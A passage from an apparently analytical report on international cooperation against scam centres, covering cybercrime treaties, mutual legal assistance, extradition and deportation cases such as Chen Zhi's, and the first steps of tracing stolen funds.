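### Dual criminality and grounds for refusal

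Fraud should be an easy case for dual criminality, because it is a crime almost everywhere. The Budapest Convention requires states to compare the conduct rather than the name of the offence, so Japan and the United States don't need identical fraud laws. About 85 per cent of states, including some that have never joined, have drawn on the convention when writing their own laws, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*.

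The rule is more likely to cause trouble when police pursue the people who supply fraudsters. If British police investigating under section 7 of the Fraud Act ask for evidence against a face-swap vendor in a country without a similar supply offence, that country may have grounds to refuse unless the police can show that the vendor took part in a particular fraud. The Budapest Convention requires countries to criminalise supplying tools for hacking and similar attacks on computers, but not tools for fraud. *Dual criminality in the digital age* (Regis, 2026) recommends common definitions of cybercrime and a dual criminality test adapted to technology.

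States also differ in how strictly they apply the rule. Albania's code, as compiled by the Cybercrime Convention Committee, forbids a court to execute a request if the conduct is not a crime in Albania. Australia's law lets the Attorney-General refuse such a request but doesn't require refusal.

Australia must refuse a request for help if it believes the case is political, if the request was made to punish someone for political opinions or similar reasons, or if a court has already acquitted the person. It must also normally refuse to help prosecute someone for an offence that carries the death penalty, which could matter if a scam-centre case includes murder charges. It must refuse, too, when helping would prejudice its sovereignty, security or national interest. Albania has a similar exception for its "important interests" and can also refuse a state that doesn't guarantee the same help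 in return.

A government that protects a scam centre can leave a request for evidence unanswered or send only part of what the prosecutor wanted, so it seldom needs to invoke a broad exception such as national interest. The Budapest Convention calls for an "expedited" response when data might disappear, but doesn't say how many days that means. Partial replies were a main problem for 37 per cent of the EU respondents in their dealings with countries outside the EU. A prosecutor who receives a partial reply may not be able to tell whether the other government is obstructing the case or the office handling the request is overworked.

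### Which states have joined

The Budapest Convention is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, but states outside the Council can join by invitation. Parties must criminalise a set of computer offences, including computer-related fraud, and give their police powers to preserve and obtain data. They must also help one another collect electronic evidence of any crime. The convention had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, according to the Cybercrime Convention Committee's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Another 13 states had been invited to join, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Timor-Leste.

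The parties have also negotiated a Second Protocol to speed up the exchange of electronic evidence. It would let police in one country ask a company in another directly for subscriber information, and it provides for emergency cooperation and joint investigations. It opened for signature in May 2022 and needs five ratifications to take effect. By October 2026 it had four (Japan, Serbia, Hungary and Costa Rica) and 48 further signatories, according to the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*. The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified it, although many of the companies that police want to ask are American. Australia, Nigeria and the Philippines belong to the convention but had not signed the protocol by June.

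The UN Convention against Cybercrime is meant for all countries. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. By 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed it and three had ratified it, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Signing does not oblige a country to answer requests for evidence, so no country has yet obtained evidence through the convention.

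Ratification has been slower than some supporters expected. When the EU's governments approved the treaty in 2025, the German technology site heise online calculated in *Unlimited Evidence Gathering* that EU members alone could supply well over half of the ratifications needed, but none of them has ratified it. Digital Watch reported that Russia wanted a threshold of 30 during the negotiations, but the three ratifications so far would fall far short of that too.

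The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists signatures up to April 2026. About 20 states have signed since then, including Canada and Indonesia. Lai (2026) reported Indonesia's signature in *Indonesia signs UN treaty to combat, prevent cybercrime*.

| State | Main role in the fraud | Budapest Convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | Host | Outside | Not signed by April 2026 |
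| Cambodia | Host | Outside | Signed |
| Laos | Host | Outside | Signed |
| United Arab Emirates | Host | Outside | Not signed by April 2026 |
| Philippines | Host | Party | Signed |
| China | Victim, and home of many organisers | Outside | Signed |
| United States | Victim | Party | Not signed by December 2026 |
| Japan | Victim | Party | Not signed by April 2026 |
| South Korea | Victim | Invited | Not signed by April 2026 |
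| Singapore | Victim | Outside | Not signed by April 2026 |
| Australia, United Kingdom | Victim | Party | Signed |

The Budapest Convention covers countries where many of the victims live, but none of the three Mekong countries with the largest compounds. Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Georgia, Nigeria, Serbia and Ukraine, which have smaller centres, are all parties. The UN convention could bring Cambodia, Laos and China into one system with Australia and Britain. Its most serious gaps are Myanmar, which has some of the largest compounds, and the United States, where the companies are based.

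Joining might change less than the table suggests, because every state in it already belongs to the UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime. That treaty, adopted in 2000, provides for MLA in serious cross-border cases that involve an organised group, and the compounds fit that description well. A Japanese prosecutor can already cite it in a request to Cambodia. The new convention would add tools for electronic evidence, such as fast preservation and a worldwide network of contact points, and would cover fraudsters who work alone. The Stimson Center's *The Accountability Gap*, a 2026 study of the laws that apply to online scams, concludes that the main problem is weak implementation and enforcement of existing laws and treaties.

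### Opting out of the court

Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, the three countries that have ratified the UN convention, all opted out of its clause on the International Court of Justice, as the convention expressly allows. Under that clause, a state with a complaint about how another applies the treaty must first negotiate and then offer arbitration. If the two cannot agree on how to arbitrate, either can take the dispute to the court.

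The three opt-outs from the clause on taking disputes to the International Court of Justice probably make little practical difference. Djibouti took France to the court in 2006 for refusing to hand over a case file, and more than two years later the judges found only that France should have given its reasons. A procedure like that doesn't help a prosecutor who needs email records before a company deletes them. The opt-outs are therefore weak evidence of how states would treat an AI agreement.

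Other conditions may matter more in routine cases. Vietnam declared that it will apply the convention through its own law, on the basis of cooperation agreements and reciprocity, so a state that refuses Vietnamese requests can expect refusals in return. Azerbaijan will treat some kinds of computer interference as crimes only if they cause serious harm, and such a threshold can make dual criminality a problem again. Russia, which first proposed the treaty, also plans to ratify with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’*.

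### The human rights objection

Critics of the UN convention fear that governments will use it against journalists, protesters and exiles. The convention requires states to help one another collect electronic evidence of any serious crime, and each state largely decides what counts as serious. A government that punishes insults to its leader with five years in prison could ask another country for the accused person's messages. Raman Jit Singh Chima of Access Now, a digital rights organisation, warned of "cyber authoritarianism at home and transnational repression across borders". The Record's *US declines to join more than 70 countries* also reports complaints that the treaty lacks specific data protections, and a warning from technology companies that it could criminalise security research.

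Defenders reply that the treaty has safeguards and that victims need it. UNODC, the treaty's secretariat, points to the treaty's human rights provisions, and a state may refuse a request it believes is meant to punish someone for their political opinions. The EU argues that the treaty respects EU law and creates a basis for cooperation with many countries that have no agreement with the EU or its members. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the treaty would help when the perpetrators, the victims and the data are all in different countries. He also called it a promise to protect privacy and dignity online.

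The right to refuse can protect an exile whose data is in Sweden, since Swedish officials can decline to send it, but it does little for someone whose data is in a country friendly with the government pursuing him. The treaty leaves most limits on surveillance to national law, so protection is weakest in countries whose laws allow the most surveillance.

The Budapest Convention also covers electronic evidence of any crime, including minor ones, so the UN convention's breadth is less unusual than its critics sometimes suggest. The two treaties differ more in who can send requests. A country outside the Council of Europe can join Budapest only if the existing parties agree to invite it, whereas any state can join the UN treaty. A treaty meant to reach host states needs to be open to all countries, but that openness also makes this one dangerous to dissidents.

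### The talks on rules and a protocol

Governments met in Vienna from 26 to 30 January 2026 to draft rules of procedure for the conference that will review how states apply the UN convention. Vietnam's representative urged them to adopt the rules quickly and appealed for more ratifications, according to DTiNews' *Vietnam urges countries to sign, ratify Hanoi cybercrime convention* (2026). The governments failed to agree, mainly over Rules 16 and 17, on the participation of non-governmental organisations.

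*What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) lists the points in dispute: how long an organisation's accreditation lasts, when its representatives may speak, and whether they may refer to the situation in a particular country. Informal talks have continued, based on a Mexican proposal.

The failure has delayed nothing so far, because the conference cannot meet until the treaty is in force. But the restriction on naming countries could greatly limit what delegates hear about scam centres, because much of the public evidence comes from researchers and charities. If these groups could not mention Cambodia or Myanmar at the conference, delegates would depend on what those governments chose to report about themselves.

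China and Russia have already proposed adding offences that involve AI, and another UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate a protocol. China's proposal would punish people who deliberately use AI to spread false information. It would also hold advertising, technical support and payment companies liable if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using their services. Russia's longer list includes extremism, offences involving historical content, and the criminal use of AI.

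The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint. Britain, for example, wants proof both that the convention is insufficient and that no other international agreement fills the gap. That proof will be hard to find for the fraud itself, because existing fraud law still covers a deception that uses a cloned voice. A new rule is easier to justify for suppliers. A narrow offence of knowingly equipping fraudsters would help with dual criminality, but China's "should have known" standard could also catch an ordinary software company that had failed to screen its customers.

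Meduza points out that the adopted convention is much narrower than Russia's original plan, which supports the defenders' claim that negotiation limited its scope. But Russia is asking for much of what was left out in the proposals for a protocol, which supports the critics.

### Police contacts and direct requests to companies

Police usually try to avoid mutual legal assistance (MLA) by calling their foreign colleagues. The Cybercrime Convention Committee estimated in 2014 that police shared data on cybercrime informally 10 to 50 times as often as states used MLA. Some also pass on information without being asked. Germany did so daily, while France and Japan did so rarely or never.

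Information that police share informally can identify a suspect, but courts often cannot use it as evidence. Australia told the committee that only material obtained through mutual legal assistance could serve as evidence there, while Finland, Hungary and Slovakia let the judge decide how much weight to give informally obtained material. Police therefore tend to use informal channels, which are faster, to find out what exists, and then send a formal request for what they need at trial.

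The round-the-clock contact points are similarly limited, since they can arrange for data to be preserved within hours but generally cannot hand it over. Some states suggested to the committee that contact points should be able to disclose stored data other than the content of messages, or handle MLA requests themselves. The committee noted that changing police powers in this way would be complex, partly because some countries require a court decision before anyone can disclose traffic data.

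Police in Europe now seek electronic evidence mainly by asking the company directly. Authorities in the EU sent 303,289 requests to eight large online companies in 2024, about 3.5 times as many as in 2018, and Google and Meta received 82 per cent of them. Europol and Eurojust put the success rate at 76 per cent, the highest since they began counting. This rate overstates how often police get all the data they request, because Google and Meta count a request as successful if they produce at least some of it.

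Companies can choose whether to comply with these requests, which mostly concern account details and connection logs. Police who want the messages themselves usually still need MLA. Some countries don't allow these requests at all, and in others the evidence may be hard to use in court. A Canadian respondent to the survey said the main complication was getting a sworn statement that the records were authentic. Companies answer fastest when there is an imminent threat to someone's life, which a fraud victim can rarely show.

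Direct requests could also produce evidence about the AI tools a fraud group used. In 2024, 8 per cent of EU officers named AI platforms among the most useful online services for their investigations, up from none the year before, compared with 54 per cent who named cryptocurrency exchanges. An AI company can provide a customer's account details and perhaps their prompts, but not if the group ran an open-weight model itself.

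The EU has created its own version of direct requests, which companies must obey. Under rules that apply from August 2026, a judge or prosecutor in one member state can order a company that offers services in the EU to produce data within 10 days, or within 8 hours in an emergency. The company must have an establishment or legal representative in the EU, so an American company cannot insist that the prosecutor go through the US government. It is uncertain whether officials will use the rules well. In late 2025, 40 per cent of EU police officers surveyed were not at all familiar with them.

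The United States offers selected partners a comparable shortcut under the CLOUD Act of 2018. It can make agreements that let each country's authorities send orders for data directly to companies in the other. Britain and Australia have such agreements in force. If the pensioner had lived in Melbourne, Australian investigators could have sent an order to the email company without going through the justice ministries and the American court. A partner's orders must concern serious crime and may not target people in the United States.

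All these shortcuts depend on a company that will answer a request, or that a friendly government can compel to answer. They do not help investigators obtain the telephones, computers and account books inside a compound in Myanmar, because only whoever controls the site can seize them.

### Joint teams, FRONTIER+ and the US-UK memorandum

In a joint investigation team, police and prosecutors from several countries work on one case under a written agreement. Each country's investigators collect evidence in their own country under its law and share it with the others, usually without a separate MLA request for every item. This suits a fraud that has victims in one member country and bank accounts in another. If the callers are in a country outside the team, prosecutors must still send it an ordinary MLA request. The Second Protocol would give its parties a legal basis for such teams when they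 have no other agreement.

FRONTIER+ is a looser arrangement, which police in Singapore and several other Asia-Pacific jurisdictions set up in 2024 to connect their national anti-scam centres. The centres can exchange information about suspect accounts and telephone numbers without going through ministries. In June 2025 Singapore's police announced that a month-long operation by seven members, including Hong Kong, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand, had led to more than 1,800 arrests. The operation shows that the centres can act together quickly. It is a weaker test of whether they can share evidence for prosecutions, because each force arrested people on its own territory, and the arrest figures do not show how many cases held up in court or whether the organisers were among the suspects.

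The United States and Britain signed a memorandum on scam centres on 3 September 2026. *US, Britain to coordinate on scam center takedowns* (Greig, 2026) reports that they agreed to run parallel investigations, share information, prioritise these cases and discuss which country should prosecute. They had already found significant overlap between their cases and planned a joint operation with private companies in London in early October.

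Because the investigations are parallel, each country keeps its own case file, and a prosecutor may still need mutual legal assistance to use the other country's evidence at trial. The memorandum mainly helps the two countries avoid duplicating work or spoiling each other's operations. They already had a CLOUD Act agreement and decades of shared police work. The compounds are in other countries, and getting suspects out of those countries is a separate problem.

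### What small groups and universal treaties have delivered

Cooperation in small groups has so far achieved more than global treaties. Members of FRONTIER+ have made arrests in joint operations, the EU has set binding deadlines for responding to requests for evidence, and Britain and Australia can send orders for data directly to American companies. The UN cybercrime convention has produced no results yet, but it is too new to call a failure. The older UN treaty on organised crime has given nearly every state a legal basis for mutual legal assistance for two decades, yet scam compounds still grew in states that belong to it.

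Cooperation also seems quicker inside the EU than outside. In the survey, 38 per cent of respondents complained about how long MLA took with other EU members, compared with 73 per cent for countries outside the EU. The real gap may be smaller, because the question about EU members had a separate option for missed deadlines, which another 25 per cent chose.

These results do not prove that a small group makes its members cooperate. States choose partners they already trust, whose courts and police resemble their own. They would probably have helped one another reasonably well without a new agreement. A group of the same size that included Myanmar and Cambodia might achieve very little.

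The Second Protocol also shows that even a limited, fairly like-minded group of countries can be slow to ratify a treaty. More than four years after the protocol opened for signature, 4 of the 82 Budapest parties had ratified it. Even so, by December 2025, between 30 and 40 countries were changing their laws to fit it, according to CADE, and 13 EU members already let their authorities issue the kind of order for subscriber data that it describes. A treaty can therefore change national practice before it takes effect, and the UN convention could do the same.

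Small groups of states have been most successful at obtaining evidence held by companies, because a government can put pressure on any company that wants customers in its territory. Collecting evidence inside a scam centre depends on the host state's police, and joining a treaty does not make them willing to do it. The Philippines has been a party to the Budapest Convention since 2018, but police officers were still among the guests at the Manila compound.

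## Extradition, deportation and competing claims to suspects

Some countries can try a suspect in his absence, but an American court generally can't begin a criminal trial without the defendant present. If he is abroad, even prosecutors with good evidence have to persuade the government there to hand him over, or wait until he travels to a country more willing to do so.

### How extradition works

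If a state fears that a suspect will flee, it first asks for his provisional arrest, which requires only a short account of the case and details of its arrest warrant. The state then has a fixed period, often between 40 and 90 days, to deliver the full extradition request. If it misses the deadline, the suspect may go free.

The full request describes the alleged conduct, the law that makes it a crime and the evidence that police have arrested the right person. A judge in the requested state then checks whether the treaty covers the offence, whether the conduct is a crime in both states and whether any ground for refusal applies. The judge doesn't decide guilt, though some countries require enough evidence to justify a trial. The suspect can usually appeal, and in many countries a minister makes the final decision.

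Under a rule called specialty, the receiving state may try an extradited person only for the offences for which the other state surrendered him, unless that state agrees to further charges. Without this rule, a government could request a critic's extradition for fraud and then try him for sedition.

법무부's *해외 해킹 조직의 총책급 범죄인, 태국에서 범죄인인도* (2026), a press release from South Korea's justice ministry, gives the dates for one such case. In May 2025 a joint operation with INTERPOL caught two Chinese men in Thailand. They had allegedly led a group that hacked the websites of mobile operators and other companies, then used stolen personal data to take more than 38 billion won (about $26 million) from Korean bank and cryptocurrency accounts. That month South Korea asked Thailand to provisionally arrest one of them, and in August it requested his extradition. After a Thai court heard the case, the authorities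 approved the request, and he landed at Incheon on 13 May 2026, a year after his capture.

The other man had reached South Korea the previous August, within about three months. A suspect who consents to extradition can often skip the hearing, but the ministry does not explain the difference in timing.

### Grounds for refusal

Some states extradite only under a treaty. The United States has no extradition treaty with Cambodia or China, while China and South Korea both have one with Cambodia. The UN convention on organised crime can take the place of an extradition treaty, but only between states that accept it for that purpose.

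Many states, including China, refuse to extradite their own citizens. Treaties often require a state that refuses for this reason to consider prosecuting the suspect in its own courts. This can work for a large fraud, but the victim state then has to send its evidence abroad through the usual slow channels. The rule also makes citizenship valuable to an organiser who has moved to a host state, because it can protect him from extradition to the countries where his victims live.

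A state that has abolished the death penalty will usually refuse to extradite someone who could face it, unless the requesting state promises not to impose it or not to carry it out. This is a practical concern in scam cases because Chinese courts have sentenced several scam bosses from Myanmar to death, according to DVB's *Cambodia extradites alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi to China* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report.

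Suspects can also argue that they would face torture or an unfair trial. In *Liu v. Poland* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Poland could not extradite a Taiwanese man to China over a large telecoms fraud because he risked ill-treatment in detention there. The ruling makes it hard for any European state to extradite fraud suspects to China.

A state can refuse extradition if it believes the charge is a pretext for punishing the suspect's political opinions. Fraud is not a political offence, but a suspect can claim that his government invented the case. A judge then has to examine another country's motives, which takes time even when the claim is false.

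### Why host states often deport instead

Deportation avoids most of this procedure by treating the suspect as a foreigner with no right to stay. Scam-centre workers often have expired visas or none, so an immigration office can order them to leave without considering the fraud. The office needs no treaty or foreign request and does not have to compare the two countries' criminal laws. Police from the suspect's own country can meet him at the airport or fly out to collect him.

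South Korea brought back 73 people from Cambodia in this way on 23 January 2026, its largest group return from a single country. Financial News' *73 Korean Gang Members Deported from Cambodia Arrive in Shorts and Slippers* (2026) reports that police executed the arrest warrants as the suspects boarded a chartered aircraft, because Korean law treats the inside of a Korean plane as Korean territory. Police accused the group of defrauding 869 Koreans of about 48.6 billion won ($33 million). If all 73 had contested extradition, Cambodian courts would have needed separate hearings for each, which could have taken months per suspect, judging by the Thai hacking case.

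Deportation is faster than extradition because it doesn't require a judge's approval. Immigration law may allow an appeal, but the person can be removed before he finds a lawyer. The host state doesn't have to consider whether the evidence is adequate, the trial will be fair or the person could face execution. The rule of specialty doesn't apply either, so the receiving state can bring any charges it likes. International law still forbids sending anyone to a place where he is likely to face torture, but that rule offers little protection to someone who never gets a court hearing.

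Deportation also removes a chance to find out who was working under duress. In October 2025, the South Korean government estimated that about 1,000 of its citizens were in Cambodian scam centres, some of them against their will (Connor, 2026, *South Korea brings home 73 scam suspects from Cambodia*). A Korean court can still consider coercion at trial, but by then the defendant may have spent months in custody, and the compound where investigators could have found support for his account may be empty.

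British judges can stop a prosecution if the authorities deliberately bypassed extradition to bring the defendant into the country, while American judges will generally allow the trial to go ahead.

For the countries where the victims live, the main drawback of deportation is that a host state normally sends people to their country of nationality. This suited South Korea, because both the suspects and the victims were Korean. It is much less useful to a country like Australia when the organiser is Chinese.

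### The Korean couple with deepfake personas

A Korean married couple in their thirties allegedly ran a romance scam ring in Cambodia from March 2024 to February 2025. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Justice Requests Extradition of Couple*, the ring used deepfake personas on chat apps to persuade people to put money into fake investments. Korean authorities count 104 victims and losses of about 12 billion won ($8.8 million), an average of roughly $85,000 per victim.

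Cambodian authorities arrested the couple in early February 2025 and released them in early June. The Asia Business Daily gives no reason for the release. In the first half of that year, South Korea's justice ministry asked Cambodia to extradite a number of suspects, but the couple were not on the list. Cambodia may have had no formal request to justify holding them longer.

In late July, Korean investigators travelled to Cambodia and, with local police, arrested the couple again. Cambodia released them a second time because, according to the newspaper, the extradition talks had taken too long. On 21 October, a Korean prosecutor and an investigator met Cambodia's vice minister of justice and asked for the couple's extradition.

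The date of the extradition request for the couple is uncertain. Jeon Sung-hwan, a prosecutor at the Korean justice ministry, told Financial News that the ministry had filed an extradition request in May 2025, but he may have meant the earlier list of other suspects. If he meant the couple, Cambodia released them in June while a request for them was pending, and their release would be much harder to explain as the result of an ordinary legal limit on detention.

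Korean officials said that while free, the couple had two rounds of plastic surgery, including work on their eyelids and noses, as part of an escape plan. Connor says only that they may have done so. The Korean ministry then secured another arrest and met twice with a Cambodian minister. In December it also held a workshop on scam crimes with UNODC in Cambodia. Jeon described the workshop as one of the ways the ministry had persuaded the government.

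The couple came home on the January flight, almost a year after their first arrest. Korea had asked for extradition, but Financial News called their return, along with 71 other people, a deportation, and neither it nor Connor mentions a hearing before a Cambodian judge. There is no sign that the deepfakes complicated the request. Fraud is a crime in both countries, and finding the couple, keeping them in custody and negotiating with ministers took up the time. Korea had advantages that a smaller or poorer victim state would lack, including a treaty and the money to send investigators repeatedly.

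The outcome of the couple's trial is unclear from press reports, but Korean courts have sentenced other people from Cambodian rings. In October 2026, a court in Busan sentenced ten of them, whom Cambodia had returned in January, to between five and nine years in prison (김, 2026, *‘캄보디아 노쇼 사기’ 국내 송환 조직원 10명 5~9년 징역형*). Their ring ran "no-show" scams, in which a fake customer places a large order with a small business, has it buy goods from a fake supplier and never turns up.

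On 3 December 2026 an appeal court upheld sentences of six and a half years and three years for two members of a Cambodian romance scam ring that had taken more than 10 billion won. One of them asked for a shorter sentence because he had identified an accomplice, according to 이 (2026), in *[단독] “공범 이름 알렸다” 감형 주장했지만...100억원 로맨스스캠 조직원, 항소심서도 실형*. The ring resembles the couple's in size and method but may be different.

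### Chen Zhi and the rival claims of China and the United States

Chen Zhi was born in China, became a Cambodian citizen and founded Prince Group, one of Cambodia's largest conglomerates. He also advised Prime Minister Hun Manet and his father, the former leader Hun Sen. In October 2025 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment charging Chen with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering, which carries a maximum sentence of 40 years. Chen and Prince Group have denied wrongdoing.

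The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* alleges that Chen ran forced-labour compounds across Cambodia and kept ledgers showing which frauds staff carried out in which rooms. He allegedly discussed beating workers who caused trouble and, in one case, specified that the victims should not be "beaten to death". Prosecutors also allege that he and his executives bribed officials and used political influence in several countries to protect the business.

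According to the department, a single network in Brooklyn moved millions of dollars from more than 250 victims in New York and elsewhere in the country. News reports often give 250 as the number of Americans defrauded by Chen's whole organisation, but the total could be much higher.

Chen was still free when the indictment became public. Cambodia's government at first said only that it did not protect criminals and did not accuse him of anything, according to *Cambodia extradites suspected crypto scam boss to China* (Bahgat, 2026). In December, under growing foreign pressure, it revoked his Cambodian citizenship. On 6 January 2026, less than three months after the indictment, it arrested him and two other Chinese citizens, Xu Ji Liang and Shao Ji Hui, and sent them to China.

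Chen's loss of citizenship made the handover much easier. A government can't ordinarily deport its own citizens, and extraditing them is often difficult. Cambodia's interior ministry said that Chen had held dual nationality, so once his Cambodian citizenship was gone, China was the obvious destination.

Cambodia called the handover an extradition, but according to its interior ministry, Chen was arrested and extradited on the same day, which left no time for a contested hearing. He seems to have had no more judicial review than someone being deported from Cambodia.

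Both countries had good reasons to want him. China could point to his nationality and to the harm scam centres had done to its citizens. The United States had publicly charged him, and there were American victims. When two states want the same person, extradition treaties usually require the government holding the suspect to consider the seriousness of the crimes, where they took place, the suspect's nationality and the order of the requests. No international court ranks the claims, so that government has considerable freedom to choose.

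China had a considerably stronger legal claim to Chen than the United States did. China has an extradition treaty with Cambodia, and the Cambodian ministry said it was acting on a Chinese request. The United States has no such treaty, and neither DVB nor Bahgat mentions an American request. Washington might therefore not have received Chen even if China had stayed out, since Cambodia might have tried him itself or left him alone.

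Jacob Daniel Sims, an expert on transnational crime at Harvard University's Asia Center, called the decision "the path of least resistance". In his view, it eased Western pressure on Cambodia and suited China, which probably preferred to keep a politically sensitive case out of American and British courts. Neither government has confirmed this account of its motives, but it is plausible because an American trial could have put evidence about bribes to officials into the public record. Hun Manet has rejected claims of collusion and told AFP that his government "did not know that he was the kingpin".

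China gained a prominent defendant and control over what he reveals. Cambodia got rid of a man whose presence had become embarrassing. American prosecutors lost the chance to try Chen, or to offer him a lighter sentence in return for naming the officials he had paid and the people who laundered his money. They kept the bitcoin already in American custody, worth about $15 billion at the time of the indictment. The indictment still stands, but Chen would probably have to leave China before an American court could try him, since China does not extradite its citizens.

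The Chinese case has moved slowly. Citing the Chinese business magazine Caixin, Zhang (2026) reports in *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury* that the authorities formally arrested Chen on 6 July, six months after he arrived. Prosecutors dropped an allegation that he had concealed criminal proceeds and added copyright infringement and intentional injury. The injury charge can carry the death penalty if the victim died or the offender used especially cruel means to cause severe injury. The case had not come to trial by late July.

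These changes also show why it matters whether the handover was really an extradition. If it was, the rule of specialty would normally require China to get Cambodia's consent before trying Chen for additional offences, but China is free to change the charges if he was in fact deported.

Cambodia has since sent other alleged members of Chen's network to China. In April it handed over Li Xiong, the former chairman of Huione Group, whose marketplace had served sellers of deepfake tools. *Cambodia* (Sasipornkarn, 2026) describes him as both deported and extradited. Li had also held Cambodian citizenship, which the government revoked.

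Cambodia extradited Liu Ren to China in June. Chinese police claim that Liu founded a group called Jinbei in 2016 on Chen's orders (Zhang, 2026, *Top operative of China-born tycoon Chen Zhi extradited from Cambodia*). They allege that it began with online gambling aimed at Chinese citizens and had run fraud compounds since 2020. Chinese police now hold several people who could testify about Prince Group, which makes it harder for American prosecutors to build a case even against defendants who are still free.

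China and the United States both accuse Chen of serious crimes, but this did not determine which country would question him or learn what he knew. An AI capability agreement could raise the same problem with higher stakes. A scientist suspected of building a forbidden system would know how to build it, so the state that detained him might gain that ability.

### Zheng Zhao and the ordinary route

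American prosecutors had more success with Zheng Zhao, a 44-year-old Chinese citizen in the Netherlands. They charged him in August 2025 with conspiracy to launder money for scam centres in Cambodia. Dutch authorities arrested him at the request of the United States and extradited him. He appeared in a California court on 23 October 2026.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Extradited for Alleged Role in Multimillion-Dollar Cryptocurrency Scam* (2026) describes a scheme with 174 identified American victims. The victims sent money to U.S. bank accounts, and the group moved more than $36.9 million from those accounts to one account at Deltec Bank in the Bahamas. Zhao and others allegedly had the bank convert the money into Tether, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, and send it to a digital wallet in Cambodia. It then went to the leaders of scam centres.

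Zhao faces up to 20 years in prison. 紫牛新闻's *涉“杀猪盘”洗钱3690万美元，中国男子从荷兰被引渡至美国，最高面临20年监禁* (2026) reports that the judge kept him in custody and set a further hearing for 30 November.

Zhao's case had few of the complications that arose over Chen. The Netherlands has an extradition treaty with the United States, money laundering is a crime in both countries, and Zhao was not a Dutch citizen. The charge doesn't carry the death penalty. American prosecutors also had a well-developed case, because eight other people had already pleaded guilty. Greig (2026), in *Dutch police extradite Chinese national accused of laundering Cambodian investment scam funds*, reports sentences of 51 months for ShengSheng He and 46 months for Jingliang Su. A court also ordered Su to pay more than $26 million in restitution (Willkie, *Member of a cryptocurrency scam network receives 46 months in prison*, 2026).

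The Netherlands could surrender Zhao only because he was there. Prosecutors say most of the money went to scam-centre leaders in Sihanoukville, on the Cambodian coast. They can avoid a similar surrender by staying in Cambodia or travelling only to countries that won't extradite them. Launderers are easier to arrest if they have to visit the countries where the banks are, and several of Zhao's alleged accomplices travelled back and forth between the United States and Phnom Penh.

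Some host states extradite fraud suspects. 서울신문's *뭐해?” “심심하다” 노인들 설레게 한 ‘문자’…120억 뜯었다* (2026) reports that Frederick Kumi, a Ghanaian influencer, went to the United States to face charges of taking $8 million from older Americans in romance scams, allegedly using false identities made with AI. This is close to the ideal case for a victim state, because it received the foreign suspect accused of defrauding its residents.

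None of the prosecutions described here depended on voice cloning. The Korean couple allegedly used deepfake photographs and videos, and Kumi allegedly used invented identities. Outsiders might find it hard to recognise a case involving a cloned voice, because the charge would usually be ordinary fraud.

### How many organisers and how many workers

Only a few of the people states have surrendered are alleged to have run a fraud network or held a senior position in one.

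| Suspect | Alleged role | Surrendered by | Sent to | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Zhi | Head of Prince Group | Cambodia | China | January 2026 |
| Korean couple | Leaders of a deepfake romance ring | Cambodia | South Korea | January 2026 |
| Li Xiong | Former chairman of Huione Group | Cambodia | China | April 2026 |
| Liu Ren | Founder of Jinbei Group | Cambodia | China | June 2026 |
| Frederick Kumi | Romance fraudster | Ghana | United States | By July 2026 |
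| Zheng Zhao | Money launderer | Netherlands | United States | October 2026 |

Cambodia sent five of the seven people in the table abroad, apparently all to the country they originally came from. Ghana and the Netherlands each sent one to a foreign victim state. The table covers only a few well-publicised cases, but the pattern fits the legal incentives. It is easier to send a suspect home than to surrender him to a third country, which takes a treaty and a willing government.

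The numbers for ordinary suspects are much larger. Connor reports that Cambodia had detained about 260 South Koreans in recent months. About 130 had gone home since October 2025, about 60 were still waiting in Cambodia, and the January flight carried 73. These figures add up to about 260 only if the 130 excludes the people on the flight, in which case Cambodia had returned roughly 200 South Koreans in under four months. Laos, Vietnam, Thailand and the Philippines had returned more than 20 others.

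The couple are the only people on the January flight whom Financial News identifies as having run a scheme. The police did not publish a breakdown by rank, so some of the other 71 may have been managers. Even if one in ten of them was, the flight would have carried about seven ordinary suspects for each person in charge.

Rank is also hard to define. Thai and Korean police arrested members of the Lungker Company ring in Thailand in June 2025, and a Seoul court sentenced one of its team leaders to 14 years in prison in February 2026 (Financial News, *Thai 'Lungker Company' team leader sentenced to 14 years in prison*, 2026). A team leader supervises callers but may know little about who owns the building or where the profits go.

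The imbalance exists partly because the industry needs many callers for each owner. But police also catch whoever is in the building when they arrive, and owners seldom need to be there. An owner can afford lawyers, a second citizenship and, if the American allegations against Chen are correct, officials who will protect him. A caller with an expired visa has none of these and can be sent home within days. The ring can then replace him through another false job advertisement, so returning large numbers of callers may do little to reduce the fraud.

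## Freezing, seizing and returning stolen money

Sending callers home does not return anyone's savings. For a victim to get money back, someone has to freeze it before the launderers spend it, a court usually has to take it from whoever holds it, and a government may have to choose between several claimants. A freeze can take a day, but the later steps can take ten years.

### From the victim's bank to the cash-out

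Victims of fake investments often pay by bank transfer. The money goes to a mule account, which its owner has lent or sold to launderers, and then through more mule accounts. An exchange or a private trader converts the money into a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency that its issuer keeps at a fixed value, normally one dollar. The launderers pass the coins through several digital wallets, then sell them for cash or spend them.

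Many fraud groups have mule accounts ready before they contact a victim, according to *Cyber-Enabled Fraud* (2026), a paper by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Later steps in the laundering can handle large sums. In Thailand, a 20-year-old suspect's wallet processed more than $122.5 million in ten months, or about $400,000 a day, INTERPOL reported.

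| Where the money is | Who can stop it | How long they have |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's account | The victim's bank | Until it sends the payment |
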